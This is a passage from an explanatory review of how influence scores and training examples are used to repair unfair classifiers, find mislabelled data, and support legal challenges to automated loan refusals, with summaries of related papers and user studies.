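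The repair methods below use different stand-ins. Sattigeri and colleagues use the predicted probability. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. Raising a prediction from 90% to 99.9% changes no decision but more than triples the logit, so a few very confident predictions can dominate the logit-based measure.

### Dropping records without retraining

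Sattigeri and colleagues designed their method for models that are too expensive to train again. They rank the training records by their effect on the smooth gap, then add the estimated effects of removing the top records directly to the model's parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{fair}}=\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in D}H^{-1}g_i,$$

where $D$ is the set of dropped records. They choose how many records to drop by checking the real gap on the validation set, which limits the harm that smoothing can do.

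The paper tested the method on a small neural network that uses the Adult census dataset to predict whether someone's income exceeds a threshold. Adjusting the network for the 500 most influential records cut the parity gap between women and men from 18 percentage points to 1 on test data. For a network that predicts who has public health insurance in California, the gap between Black and white people fell from 22 points to 1. The paper presents the loss of accuracy as a trade-off curve and describes it as not substantial.

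The third test used CivilComments, a collection of internet comments that people had rated for toxicity, to measure whether a classifier flags comments that mention Muslims at a different rate than other comments. With a linear classifier on top of the language model BERT, the gap fell from 24.6 points to 1.1. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, fell only from 58.4% to 57.1%, but it started just 8.4 points above the 50% that a classifier would get by flagging nothing, which would also eliminate the gap.

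These results are good evidence that the adjusted models treat the groups more alike, but weaker evidence that the 500 records caused the gap. The formula above leaves out the factor $1/n$, and the method's approximation of the Hessian can have the wrong overall scale. Sattigeri and colleagues therefore try several scales and keep the one that gives the smallest validation gap. The adjustment is a step in a helpful direction whose size has been tuned, and retraining without the 500 records might give a different model.

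In its main experiments, *DIVINE* removes 5% of the training data at a time, starting with the records that contribute most to unfairness, and retrains a logistic regression after each removal. It defines unfairness as the gap between groups in true-positive rates plus the gap in true-negative rates. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend within two years, removing the first 10% of records cut unfairness between racial groups by almost 70% and accuracy by 2%. This result used influence scores alone, without the step that gives the method its name, selecting records that also differ from one another.

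The 70% figure describes the gap on the training data, which was also used to compute the scores. Unfairness usually decreased on separate test data too, though plain scores gave unexpected results on a law school dataset. A bank should report the test figure, because future applicants are not in its training data.

### Reweighting

Deleting a record is a large change, and the linear estimate is more reliable for small ones. Wang, Wu and He (2024), in *FairIF*, adjust every record's weight slightly and then retrain. Let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the current gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the estimated changes in those gaps per unit of extra weight on record $i$. FairIF chooses the weight changes $\varepsilon_i$ that minimise

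$$\Big(G_++\sum_i a_i\varepsilon_i\Big)^2+\Big(G_-+\sum_i b_i\varepsilon_i\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\varepsilon\rVert.$$

The squared terms penalise overshooting as much as falling short, and the last term keeps the weight changes small. At the minimum, each record's weight changes in proportion to a fixed combination of its two effects, so the correction spreads over the whole dataset.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the total loss in each group instead of a smoothed fairness measure. It estimates how removing each training record would change those losses, then reduces the weight of records whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the other. A linear program finds the smallest total reduction in weight that achieves a chosen improvement. Loss is an indirect guide to approval rates, since two groups can have the same loss and very different approval rates.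 The printed formula also adds up losses within a group instead of averaging them, so if the advantaged group is larger, a record that helps everyone equally can appear to favour that group.

The table gives gaps in percentage points and accuracies in per cent. The odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities.

| Method | Dataset | Measure | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
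|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping, Sattigeri and colleagues | CivilComments | Parity | 24.6 | 1.1 | 58.4 (balanced) | 57.1 (balanced) |
| Reweighting, *FairIF* | Adult | Odds | 30.2 | 17.0 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| Reweighting, *FairIF* | COMPAS | Odds | 18.3 | 15.6 | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| Reweighting, *FairIF* | CelebA | Odds | 24.9 | 12.2 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Reweighting, *IFFair* | Adult | Odds | 20.2 | 14.2 | 84.2 | 84.1 |
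| Reweighting, *IFFair* | COMPAS | Odds | 28.2 | 11.8 | 62.0 | 61.7 |

We can't rank the methods from these figures because the two teams started with different models. Before repair, the models' accuracy differed by 14 points on Adult, and their odds gaps differed by 10 points on COMPAS. In every row, reweighting lowered accuracy by less than one point. The size of the fairness improvement is much less predictable. FairIF closed half of the gap on CelebA but only 15% on COMPAS.

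A bank should also try a simpler method first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared IFFair with a method that needs no influence scores and weights each record inversely to how common its combination of group and label is. On COMPAS, the simpler method left an odds gap of 7.6 points, smaller than IFFair's 11.8, but accuracy fell to 59.2%. On a German credit dataset, it increased the gap from 19.6 to 42.8 points, while IFFair reduced it to 5.2. Influence scores seem to help most in keeping accuracy high and avoiding such increases in the gap.

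### Changing labels and groups

Yao and Liu ask what would happen to the gap if a training record had a different label, different features, or came from a different group. The formula is the one for relabelling a record, applied to the gap. If $\tilde g_i$ is the gradient of the altered record, the estimated change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla M(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}(g_i-\tilde g_i).$$

Changing a record's group is harder than changing its label because other facts would change too. A woman's income and job history, for example, might have been different if she had been a man. Yao and Liu train a neural network to translate records from one group into plausible records from the other while changing them as little as possible. The original model then labels the new records, which is the weakest step because that model's fairness is in question. Yao and Liu also stress that the translations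 are approximations, not results of causal inference.

They replaced the highest-scoring records with altered versions and retrained ten times, using COMPAS, Adult, CelebA and 1,000 artificial records. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equality of opportunity (which compares only true-positive rates) all improved. On COMPAS, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that imposes fairness during training. A plot of estimated against actual changes in the COMPAS parity gap was roughly a straight line.

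Changing labels worked well on the real datasets but not on the artificial one, whose labels were all correct. When Yao and Liu added errors to the artificial labels, changing labels worked better on that dataset. This suggests that wrong labels contribute to the gaps in the real data, but doesn't prove it. Changing a correct label can also close a parity gap. If the bank in the earlier example falsely records one minority default as a repayment, the minority's predicted rate rises from 40% to 60%.

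Adding a genuine record is more honest than deleting one because it discards no evidence. One more minority repayment would raise the predicted rate to 50%, just as deleting a default would. To get new records, however, the bank has to lend to more minority applicants and accept the outcomes, which may include defaults.

### Who bears the cost of a repair

A change in overall accuracy does not show which group gained and which lost. On COMPAS, FairIF cut the difference in accuracy between groups from 2.1 points to 0.3, while overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points. If the groups are equally large and the same group stayed ahead, most of the gap closed because accuracy fell by about 1.5 points in the better-served group, while it rose by only about 0.3 in the other. On FairFace, a collection of photographs, the same assumptions imply that accuracy shifted from one group to the other, with a loss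 of 1.6 points for one and a gain of 1.5 for the other.

A gap score doesn't distinguish between such repairs. The bank with fifteen borrowers can close its approval gap by deleting one minority default, after which it approves everyone, or by deleting seven of the eight majority repayments, after which it refuses everyone. If repayment rates stay the same, 60% of minority borrowers will default after the first repair, leaving the bank with losses and the borrowers with debts. The second repair denies credit to the 80% of majority applicants who would have repaid, and doesn't help the minority.

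People in the training data can lose influence too. *DIVINE* includes a test on the LSAT dataset of law school records, where the model predicts from grades, an admission test and sex whether students pass their first year. When plain influence scores were used to select the first 5% of the training data for removal, 80% of the selected records were women's, although women made up only 45% of the training data. The original model had classified only 26% of the selected records correctly, compared with 60% of the whole dataset, and the model trained without them performed poorly. In a separate count for this dataset, only 72 records widen the gap, so most of the roughly 760 removed may not have widened it.

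Selecting records that also differed from one another lowered the share of women to 50%. The first eight records on this list included five women with high grades who had failed. If those failures are real, deleting the records hides something the law schools ought to investigate.

FairIF's reweighting has a similar effect on a smaller scale. For CelebA, it tended to give more weight to photographs of blond men, who are rare in the data, and less to those of blond women, who are common. Every photograph is kept, but some people's records still count for less because of what other people's records are like. A bank that reweights loans should therefore report approvals and errors for each group before and after reweighting, along with whose records were given less weight.

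### Are the data to blame?

All these methods will flag some records as contributing to the gap in almost any model that has one. When training has finished without regularization, the records' gradients sum to zero, and so do their scores for the gap. Unless every score is zero, some records must have negative scores, even if every record is correct. In the fifteen-borrower example, the three minority defaults have strongly negative scores, although they are real defaults and the model's repayment rates are accurate.

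Sometimes a faulty record does cause unfairness. *DIVINE* gives an example with five points that a logistic regression classifies perfectly. Adding a sixth point with the wrong label for its position raises the unfairness from 0 to 1, out of a maximum of 2. Influence on the loss singles out a harmless outlier, while influence on unfairness singles out the added point. The example shows that the two scores can differ in a useful way, but the wrong point was known in advance.

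The learning algorithm may also cause part of the gap. An analyst can estimate its share with Shapley values by treating the algorithm as one more contributor alongside the training records.

Shapley values average a contributor's effect over all the orders in which the contributors could join. If a rule that treats everyone alike makes the decisions until the algorithm joins, the algorithm's share is the average gap it produces on random training sets of every size. Its share is nearly the whole gap if small samples already produce almost the full gap. This would happen if the algorithm handled one group badly whatever the data, but also if every part of the dataset were biased in the same way. A large share for the algorithm therefore shows that no particular records are needed to produce the gap, but not whether the dataset as a whole is biased.

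A bank can test these explanations more directly. It can train several kinds of model on the same loans, and if the gap changes a lot between them, the choice of algorithm matters. It can also train the same kind of model on loans whose labels it has checked to see whether the gap shrinks, which would mean the labels matter. Both can be true, since a flexible model may reproduce a labeling error that a simpler one would average out.

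### Finding biased labels

If a bank's staff wrongly recorded late payments as defaults mainly for one group, a model could satisfy equalized odds on those labels and still treat that group unfairly.

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tested whether influence scores can find wrong labels. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. For each training image, they averaged its influence on the test images that the network got wrong. A threshold on this average flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

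The method worked much less well on chest X-rays, where Jørgensen and colleagues relabelled 20% of the images showing fluid around the lungs as showing none. The wrong labels still had higher scores on average, but many correct ones scored highly too. In one example, three of the ten most harmful training images had a wrong label. If 10% of all the training labels were wrong, ten random images would include at least three wrong labels about 7% of the time, so this example alone is weak evidence that the scores identify wrong labels. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the images well. They also computed the scores from the network's last layer only, which may have made the scores less reliable.

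In both experiments, the group with the wrong labels was a digit or a disease, not a demographic group. Yao and Liu come closer to the demographic case with the Adult dataset, where they changed labels at rates that depended on the person's group. The records with the highest scores for changing a label contained far more of the altered labels than a random selection did, and correcting those labels made the model fairer.

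The digit experiment also had correct test labels, which a bank may lack. If the same staff recorded the outcomes in the bank's training and validation data, the model will reproduce their errors, and those predictions will match the validation labels. The wrongly labelled loans will then look helpful. To use the method, the bank needs enough validation cases from each group, with outcomes it has confirmed independently, for example from payment records.

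## Using training examples to contest a decision

A bank that finds wrong or biased labels in its loan data can repair its model for future applicants, but an applicant the old model refused wants that decision changed. To get it changed, the applicant needs a legal right to challenge the refusal and a reason the bank must answer. The main laws in the European Union and the United States entitle applicants to information about a refusal, but none requires a lender to name the training examples behind it.

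### What a refused applicant can demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. A bank, for example, may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the bank relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the current text may differ.

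Sometimes the lender gets the applicant's credit score from another company. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such a score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. Yet the score that the assessment company disclosed to her indicated very good credit. The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessment company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because they are not concise and intelligible. The main purpose of the explanation is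 to let people contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

An applicant could argue that a few highly influential loans belong to the "procedure and principles" behind a refusal. But Article 15 gives people access to data about themselves, and a past borrower's record is someone else's data. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after the woman's own, so that she could check its explanation. The Court of Justice left the data protection authority or a court to inspect such data and decide how much an applicant may see.

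The training data may include the records of applicants who have borrowed from the bank before. If so, Article 15 gives them access to their own record, and Article 16 entitles them to have errors in it corrected, but not errors in other people's records.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It doesn't mention training examples either.

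The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act, but apparently not Article 86. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed provisions, which don't include the chapter containing Article 86. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are listed, and they apply to credit models only from 2 December 2027. In December 2026, a bank can therefore argue that its model isn't yet a high-risk system and that Article 86 doesn't cover it. An applicant can reply that this would leave Article 86 without effect for more than a year after its start date. Until a court or legislator settles this, the GDPR is the safer basis for a challenge.

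In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender has to give the principal reasons, such as too much debt for the applicant's income, and saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and explain the right to dispute errors in it. These adverse-action notices concern the applicant's own circumstances, so a lender can comply without mentioning any past borrower.

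### What counts as a reason to change a decision

These laws leave open which evidence should make a challenge succeed. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 public submissions on an Australian proposal for AI ethics principles, which included contestability. Submitters agreed that contestability should protect individuals and thought it required the same processes as a challenge to a human decision, but they disagreed about what contestability is. Most submissions came from academics and businesses, so they are weak evidence of what refused applicants want.

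In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. They define contestability by the lower standard, which requires a serious possibility of error. If training examples are ranked by their influence on a loan denial, a suspicious record near the top may therefore justify a review even if it isn't enough to reverse the denial.

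Huang and Grote then ask how well counterfactual explanations meet the lower standard. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's features that would have changed the result, such as a $5,000 higher income. Many of these explanations can be true at once, so a bank that wants to avoid a challenge can pick a harmless one. An applicant who suspects discrimination would also have to test combinations of characteristics. For example, a model might refuse a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man but approve a white man, all with the same finances. With ten characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test. Huang and Grote propose that applicants choose several changes to test themselves, with help from a case worker.

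Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common feature-based explanations can't justify overturning a decision. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which makes no financial sense. The model is then wrong about someone with similar features, but it may still be right about the applicant. They prove versions of this result for three kinds of explanation, and these hold even when the applicant's intuition about what makes sense is correct.

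They accept three other kinds of evidence: an error in the applicant's own data, if correcting it would change the decision; a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job; and disagreement between equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. They judge a decision by whether the applicant's true probability of repayment, given the features, meets the bank's cut-off. If 8 of 20 equally good networks approve the applicant, either those 8 are wrong or the other 12 are, so the bank's procedure gets this person's case wrong at least 40% of the time.

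That is a good reason to look at the case again, but it doesn't mean the refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right decision, all 12 networks that refuse the applicant are right. The 40% describes the bank's procedure before anyone knows which network it will produce.

Neither account covers influence scores. The closest case in Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme is an error in the applicant's own data. By the same reasoning, an error in someone else's training record could justify reversing the decision if the bank confirmed the error and the model's decision changed after the correction.

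### What an influential record could reveal

An applicant who sees a list of influential loans might use it to look for three kinds of fault in the bank's data.

| Possible fault | Example | Evidence needed besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The bank recorded a default by someone who repaid | The borrower's payment history |
| Unsuitable population | Loans to small businesses in a model for personal loans | The origin of the loans, and a test showing that they worsen predictions for people like the applicant |
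| Past discrimination | Staff recorded late payments as defaults mainly for one group | A comparison of how staff recorded similar late payments in each group |

An influence score alone can't reveal a wrong label, because the formula uses only the trained model, the applicant's case and the record as the bank entered it. If two past borrowers have identical features and both records show a default, they get identical scores, even if one of them repaid.

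A record with a high influence score can still be more likely than others to have a wrong label. Suppose that 1% of the bank's labels are wrong and that a wrongly labelled record is ten times as likely as a correct one to be among the ten highest-scoring records for an applicant. About 9% of the records on such lists would then have a wrong label. That is enough reason to check them, though most would be correct.

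The origin of a loan affects its score only if the model has a feature for it. Even then, the score doesn't show whether the model should have learned from that loan. In a medical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan man because vegan diets often contain too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A list of influential patients could show him which pattern the model applied, but he would need his diagnosis to show that the pattern doesn't fit him.

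Discrimination is even harder to see in a single record. A bank may follow its rules exactly when it records a default after three late payments, and the unfairness becomes visible only when that record is compared with those of people in another group whose three late payments the bank forgave. This comparison may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The 2026 regulation from the European Parliament and Council extends an exception in the AI Act so that more companies can use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary.

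### Changing labels until the decision changes

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, search for a few training labels that, if changed before retraining, would change the network's decision about one person. They call the altered training data a counterfactual dataset.

Their method ranks the training records in two ways and averages the results. One ranking replaces the network with a linear regression, whose prediction for a case $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels:

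$$\hat y=\sum_i z_iy_i,\qquad (z_1,\dots,z_n)=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top},$$

where $X$ is the table of training features. Changing label $i$ from 0 to 1 changes this prediction by exactly $z_i$, so the records with the largest $z_i$, positive or negative, come first. The other ranking compares the network's hidden units, which are either active or inactive for a given input. Records that activate nearly the same units as the person's case come first.

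The method then changes the top label, retrains the network and checks whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the method changes the top two labels, and so on up to a limit. The user can also restrict the search, for example to people whose result would stay the same if their recorded sex were different. This search looks for unfairness that a simple test of the features would miss.

This is closely related to influence functions, although Kim and colleagues present it as an alternative to them. In a linear regression, $z_i$ is the influence estimate for relabelling a record.

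They tested the method on 1,113 people from seven datasets. The second-to-last column counts the people for whom the method found a counterfactual dataset, and the last column counts those for whom a search that picked labels at random found one.

| Dataset | People tested | Training records | Most labels changed | Found by the method | Found at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
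| Student | 121 | 389 | 1 | 20 | 13 |
| German credit | 182 | 600 | 1 | 38 | 17 |
| COMPAS | 200 | 3,702 | 4 | 27 | 10 |
| Credit card default | 200 | 18,000 | 18 | 18 | 5 |
| Bank marketing | 200 | 18,292 | 19 | 24 | 9 |
| Adult | 200 | 27,132 | 28 | 44 | 15 |

For the three small datasets, Kim and colleagues also tried every eligible label. In the German credit data, changing one label could reverse the result for 38 of the 182 people (21%). The method found such a label for all 38, and for 20 of them it did so at the first attempt. In the student data, it missed 4 of 24 such people. On the four larger datasets, changing up to 0.1% of the labels reversed the result for 9% to 22% of people. These figures are minimums because there were too many combinations to try them all. For 15 of the 800 people tested in these larger datasets, changing the top-ranked label was enough.

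They also tried four ways of computing influence functions but dropped them as too slow. On the student data, these took from just under one hour to 70 hours per person. Those times are due more to the software than to the formula. The network has only about 2,300 parameters, so building and inverting its Hessian takes roughly 14 billion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes at most. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether influence scores would have found the decisive labels. Retraining this network took a third of a second, so trying every eligible label for one person took about a minute at most, and an analyst would hardly need influence scores to rank the labels first.

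Kim and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that only the changed labels could alter a result, but they report no repeats with other seeds. Someone whose result changes when one label is changed might also get a different result from a new seed alone.

The random search suggests that many of these results were fragile. In the German credit data, the search tried about a tenth of the eligible labels for each person. If each of the 38 people's results had depended on exactly one label, the search would have succeeded for about 4 people, but it succeeded for 17. Many of these people must have had several labels that would each have changed the result on their own. It would be misleading to tell such a person that one particular past borrower caused the refusal.

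Kim and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual dataset can refute the claim that training and prediction were fair. It can do so only if someone shows that the labels it changes were originally wrong. If a bank narrowly refused an applicant, replacing a few correct labels with false ones could also produce an approval. The method is better suited to picking out labels for a reviewer to check.

### When a decision depends on a stranger's record

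Some researchers object to a decision that depends on one training record, even when the record is correct. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, imagine a person in reasonable financial health whose car loan depends on whether an unrelated person once applied to the same bank. They argue that such a decision is arbitrary because it follows from a chance event rather than from criteria the bank can justify.

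They define a person's leave-one-out unfairness as

$$\max_i\;\Pr\left[h_S(x)\neq h_{S\setminus i}(x)\right],$$

where $h_S(x)$ is the decision on the person's case $x$ after training on the data $S$, $S\setminus i$ is the same data without record $i$, and the probability covers the randomness in training. The maximum makes this a worst case. If removing one record out of 100,000 would certainly reverse the decision, the person's unfairness is 1, even if none of the other records matters.

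To measure how often removing one training record changes a prediction, researchers trained one network on each full dataset and then up to 100 more, each without one randomly chosen record. At least one removal changed the prediction for about 7% of people in the German credit data, 10% in the Adult income data and 77% of cases in a face-matching task. The true rates could be higher, since the researchers tried only a sample of the possible removals. The face-matching figure is less reliable because the program also created new pairs of faces during training, which added another source of variation.

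Removing one 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education from the Adult data changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the total. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree. The network had predicted with 87% confidence that she earned more than $50,000 a year, but after the man was removed, it predicted that she did not.

Black and Fredrikson gave the networks in each experiment the same random seed and starting parameters. They then repeated the tests with other seeds and network designs, and the problem persisted in all of them, though its size varied. Removing a record can still change the training batches, so some of the 603 changes may have been unrelated to the man's age, job or income.

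Linear models were much more stable on every dataset except the faces. In the credit and income data, the few predictions that changed were all within ten percentage points of 50%. Training networks to resist deliberately altered inputs raised the rate in the Adult data to about 25%. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* also includes a proof that differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record on training, puts an upper limit on the problem.

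The argument from arbitrariness is strongest in cases like the 51-year-old woman's, where the network made its prediction with high confidence, the man had little in common with her, and the bank could give no reason why his record should matter. It is weaker for someone close to the cut-off. Any cut-off that a bank learns from data will move slightly when the data change, and someone will always be close enough for that to change their decision. A bank may be applying a defensible rule when it refuses an applicant with an estimated 49.9% chance of repaying, even if one more training record would have raised the estimate to 50.1%.

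A decision may also depend on one record because that record is the best available evidence about people like the applicant, as in the long-tail theory that Feldman and Zhang tested. Stable decisions aren't necessarily fair either, since a bank that refused everyone would have no leave-one-out unfairness.

Even convincing evidence that the refusal was arbitrary doesn't show that the bank should have approved the loan. If one training record decided the outcome, an approval would have been just as arbitrary. The bank could respond by gathering more information about the applicant, averaging the predictions of many networks, or having a person decide. In Huang and Grote's terms, arbitrariness is enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision.

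### From a score to a new decision

The review should start with the applicant's own data. Huang and Grote imagine a woman whose mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Showing her the bank's record and asking whether it is correct would reveal the error more reliably than any explanation of the model. The bank could then correct the record and run the model again without looking at any training data.

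If the applicant's data are correct, the bank can check the training records next. An independent expert may have to do or supervise this check, because the applicant usually can't see those records and the bank has an interest in the outcome.

1. Replay the original training run and confirm that it reproduces the refusal.
2. Compute the influence scores for the applicant's case, then select the 100 highest-scoring records and 100 others at random.
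3. Replay the run once for each selected record, changing its label if the suspicion is a clerical error and leaving it out if the loan may not belong in the data. Note every change that reverses the decision.
4. Have a person check the records that reversed the decision against payment histories and contracts. Mix in some ordinary records, and don't tell the reviewer which ones would help the applicant. A record that merely looks odd doesn't count as an error.
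5. Correct every confirmed error, including any whose correction hurts the applicant. Replay the original run with the corrected data, then train at least 20 networks with new seeds on the original data and 20 on the corrected data.
6. Give the results to someone with the authority to approve the loan.

If checking documents takes little effort, the reviewer should look at all 200 records in the fourth step, because several small errors can together reverse a decision even if none would alone.

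Suppose the applicant is a fisher and the bank has lent to few fishers. The replay reproduces the refusal, and changing any one of three labels turns it into an approval. The reviewer finds that two of the three borrowers did default, but the payment history shows that the third repaid in full. After that label is corrected, the original run approves the applicant. With new seeds, 6 of 20 networks approve the applicant before the correction and 15 of 20 after it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The applicant now has a documented error, evidence that it changed the decision of the network the bank used, and evidence that it also makes refusal more likely when the network is retrained with other seeds.

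The result would be harder to interpret if correcting the record changed the original run's decision, but runs with new seeds produced 6 approvals before the correction and 7 after it. The applicant could rightly say that this network would have approved the loan if the bank had kept accurate records. The bank could answer that any trivial change might have had the same effect. To test that, it can replay the original run a few dozen times, each time changing a different label that should have no bearing on the case. If many of those changes also reverse the decision, the refusal was fragile, and a person should decide the application again. If none of them does, the false default is a much better explanation for the refusal.

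If correcting the record changes nothing, the bank should still correct it, but the applicant has to find another ground.

A complaint about discrimination or an unsuitable source of loans needs a different test, because the fault lies in many records. For discrimination, the reviewer could take 200 similar late payments from each of two groups. If staff recorded 60 of them as defaults in one group and 30 in the other, the difference is too large to put down to chance. The bank then has to relabel all late payments by one rule and retrain the model. For an unsuitable source, it has to retrain the model without any loans from that source, then check whether predictions improve for other borrowers like the applicant.

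The person who makes the final decision also has to consider evidence that isn't in the training records. For example, an applicant with a new job contract may deserve the loan even if every record that influenced the refusal is correct.

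## How people judge decisions explained by training examples

A person refused a loan has to decide whether to challenge the decision before an expert replays training runs and checks records. The bank might explain the refusal by showing the applicant a few past borrowers. The applicant may find this explanation satisfying, notice that the model treats some people unfairly, or find a fault that the bank has to answer. One of these can happen without the others. For example, an applicant may rightly suspect discrimination but have no evidence of it. Most user studies have measured satisfaction, trust or perceived fairness, and the best-known ones showed people similar cases, not influential ones.

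### Similar cases and perceived justice

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, ran three UK studies on automated decisions that go against someone, such as a refused loan or a frozen bank account. They compared four kinds of explanation. One described a similar past customer. For example, when Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance, the insurer tells her about Claire, a 38-year-old with similar driving habits who had an accident the following year. The other three showed how much each feature counted, what change would have altered the result, or statistics about people in the same demographic categories. (Binns and colleagues call the feature explanation "input influence", but it doesn't involve training examples.) They invented all the cases and explanations without using a real model.

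In the first study, 19 people thought aloud as they read the cases. Several objected to judging one person by what another had done. One said that a lender should look at the applicant's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". This objection applies to almost any statistical model, and explaining a decision with a similar case only makes the reliance on other people easier to see.

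The second study randomly divided 325 people into five groups of 65. Each group read 12 cases with one kind of explanation or none, and rated whether the process was fair, the factors were appropriate and the outcome was deserved. The kind of explanation made little difference to the ratings. But with groups of this size, the study could easily have missed differences smaller than half a standard deviation.

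In the third study, 65 people compared explanations from four lenders or four insurers that had turned down the same person, each giving a different kind of explanation. This time the ratings differed clearly, and explanations that showed a similar case did worst. Participants consistently rated the process as less fair and the factors as less appropriate when shown a similar case than when told what would have changed the result. A refused applicant usually gets one explanation from one lender, which is closer to the second study, so a bank's choice to show similar borrowers may have little effect on how fair a refusal seems.

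### Noticing that a model is biased

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used the same four kinds of explanation but generated them from a real model, a logistic regression that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. They recruited 160 US crowdworkers. Some saw predictions from a model trained on the original data, and others from one trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. About 20 people saw each combination of explanation and model. Each person judged six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. The researchers chose two of the six from defendants whose predictions had depended on race in the original model.

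For the similar-case explanation, a program looked for people in the training data with exactly the same features as the defendant and reported what share of them had the predicted outcome. If it found none, it showed the nearest match.

Participants rated the repaired model as fairer than the original, and rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. Stating that a different race would have changed the result exposed these predictions most effectively. But this worked only for people who objected to using race, and a third of the participants considered its use fair or were neutral. Explanations that showed similar cases led to somewhat lower fairness ratings than the two explanations that describe the model as a whole (p = 0.06 and p = 0.08).

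Those low ratings don't show that similar cases help people notice racial bias. The predictions that depended on race were all close calls, with the original model 52% confident on average. One participant complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. This is a sensible complaint about weak evidence, not about race. All 22 had the same recorded race as the defendant, so their outcomes couldn't show how the model treats anyone else.

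Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a model that discriminates much more crudely. It predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it predicted that everyone would pass, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

In one study, 83 people each saw eight candidates, with one of three amounts of explanation. The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second also saw accuracy figures. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and short profiles of the three most similar past candidates. Everything in the explanations was true. The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and trusted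 it more than the first group did.

Participants saw the charts and the similar candidates together, so the study can't show how much the similar candidates contributed. It does show how an accurate example can mislead. The profiles gave past candidates' real exam results, not the model's predictions, so a participant could see a similar Black man who had passed without learning that the model would have failed him too.

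The study also shows that people can suspect a problem with a model without being able to make a valid complaint about it. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people wrote that something was wrong with how the model handled race or gender. Across all three groups, only three people came close to identifying which facts drove the predictions, and none got it completely right.

### Studies with influential examples

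At least four user studies, all from 2024 or earlier, have shown people training examples chosen by their effect on a model. None asked participants to contest a decision about a person, and no later studies of this kind appear to exist. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) proposes a relevance score for comparing selections of 1 to 25 examples, but does not appear to test the selections with users.

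Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, studied predictions of which water pipes will fail. They trained one network that was right 90% of the time and another that was right 55%. Participants saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, or both. Seeing influential pipes raised trust, but only in the accurate network. The comparison with the bottom ten is hard to interpret because, if the ranking kept the signs of the scores, those pipes were the strongest evidence against the prediction rather than pipes with little influence.

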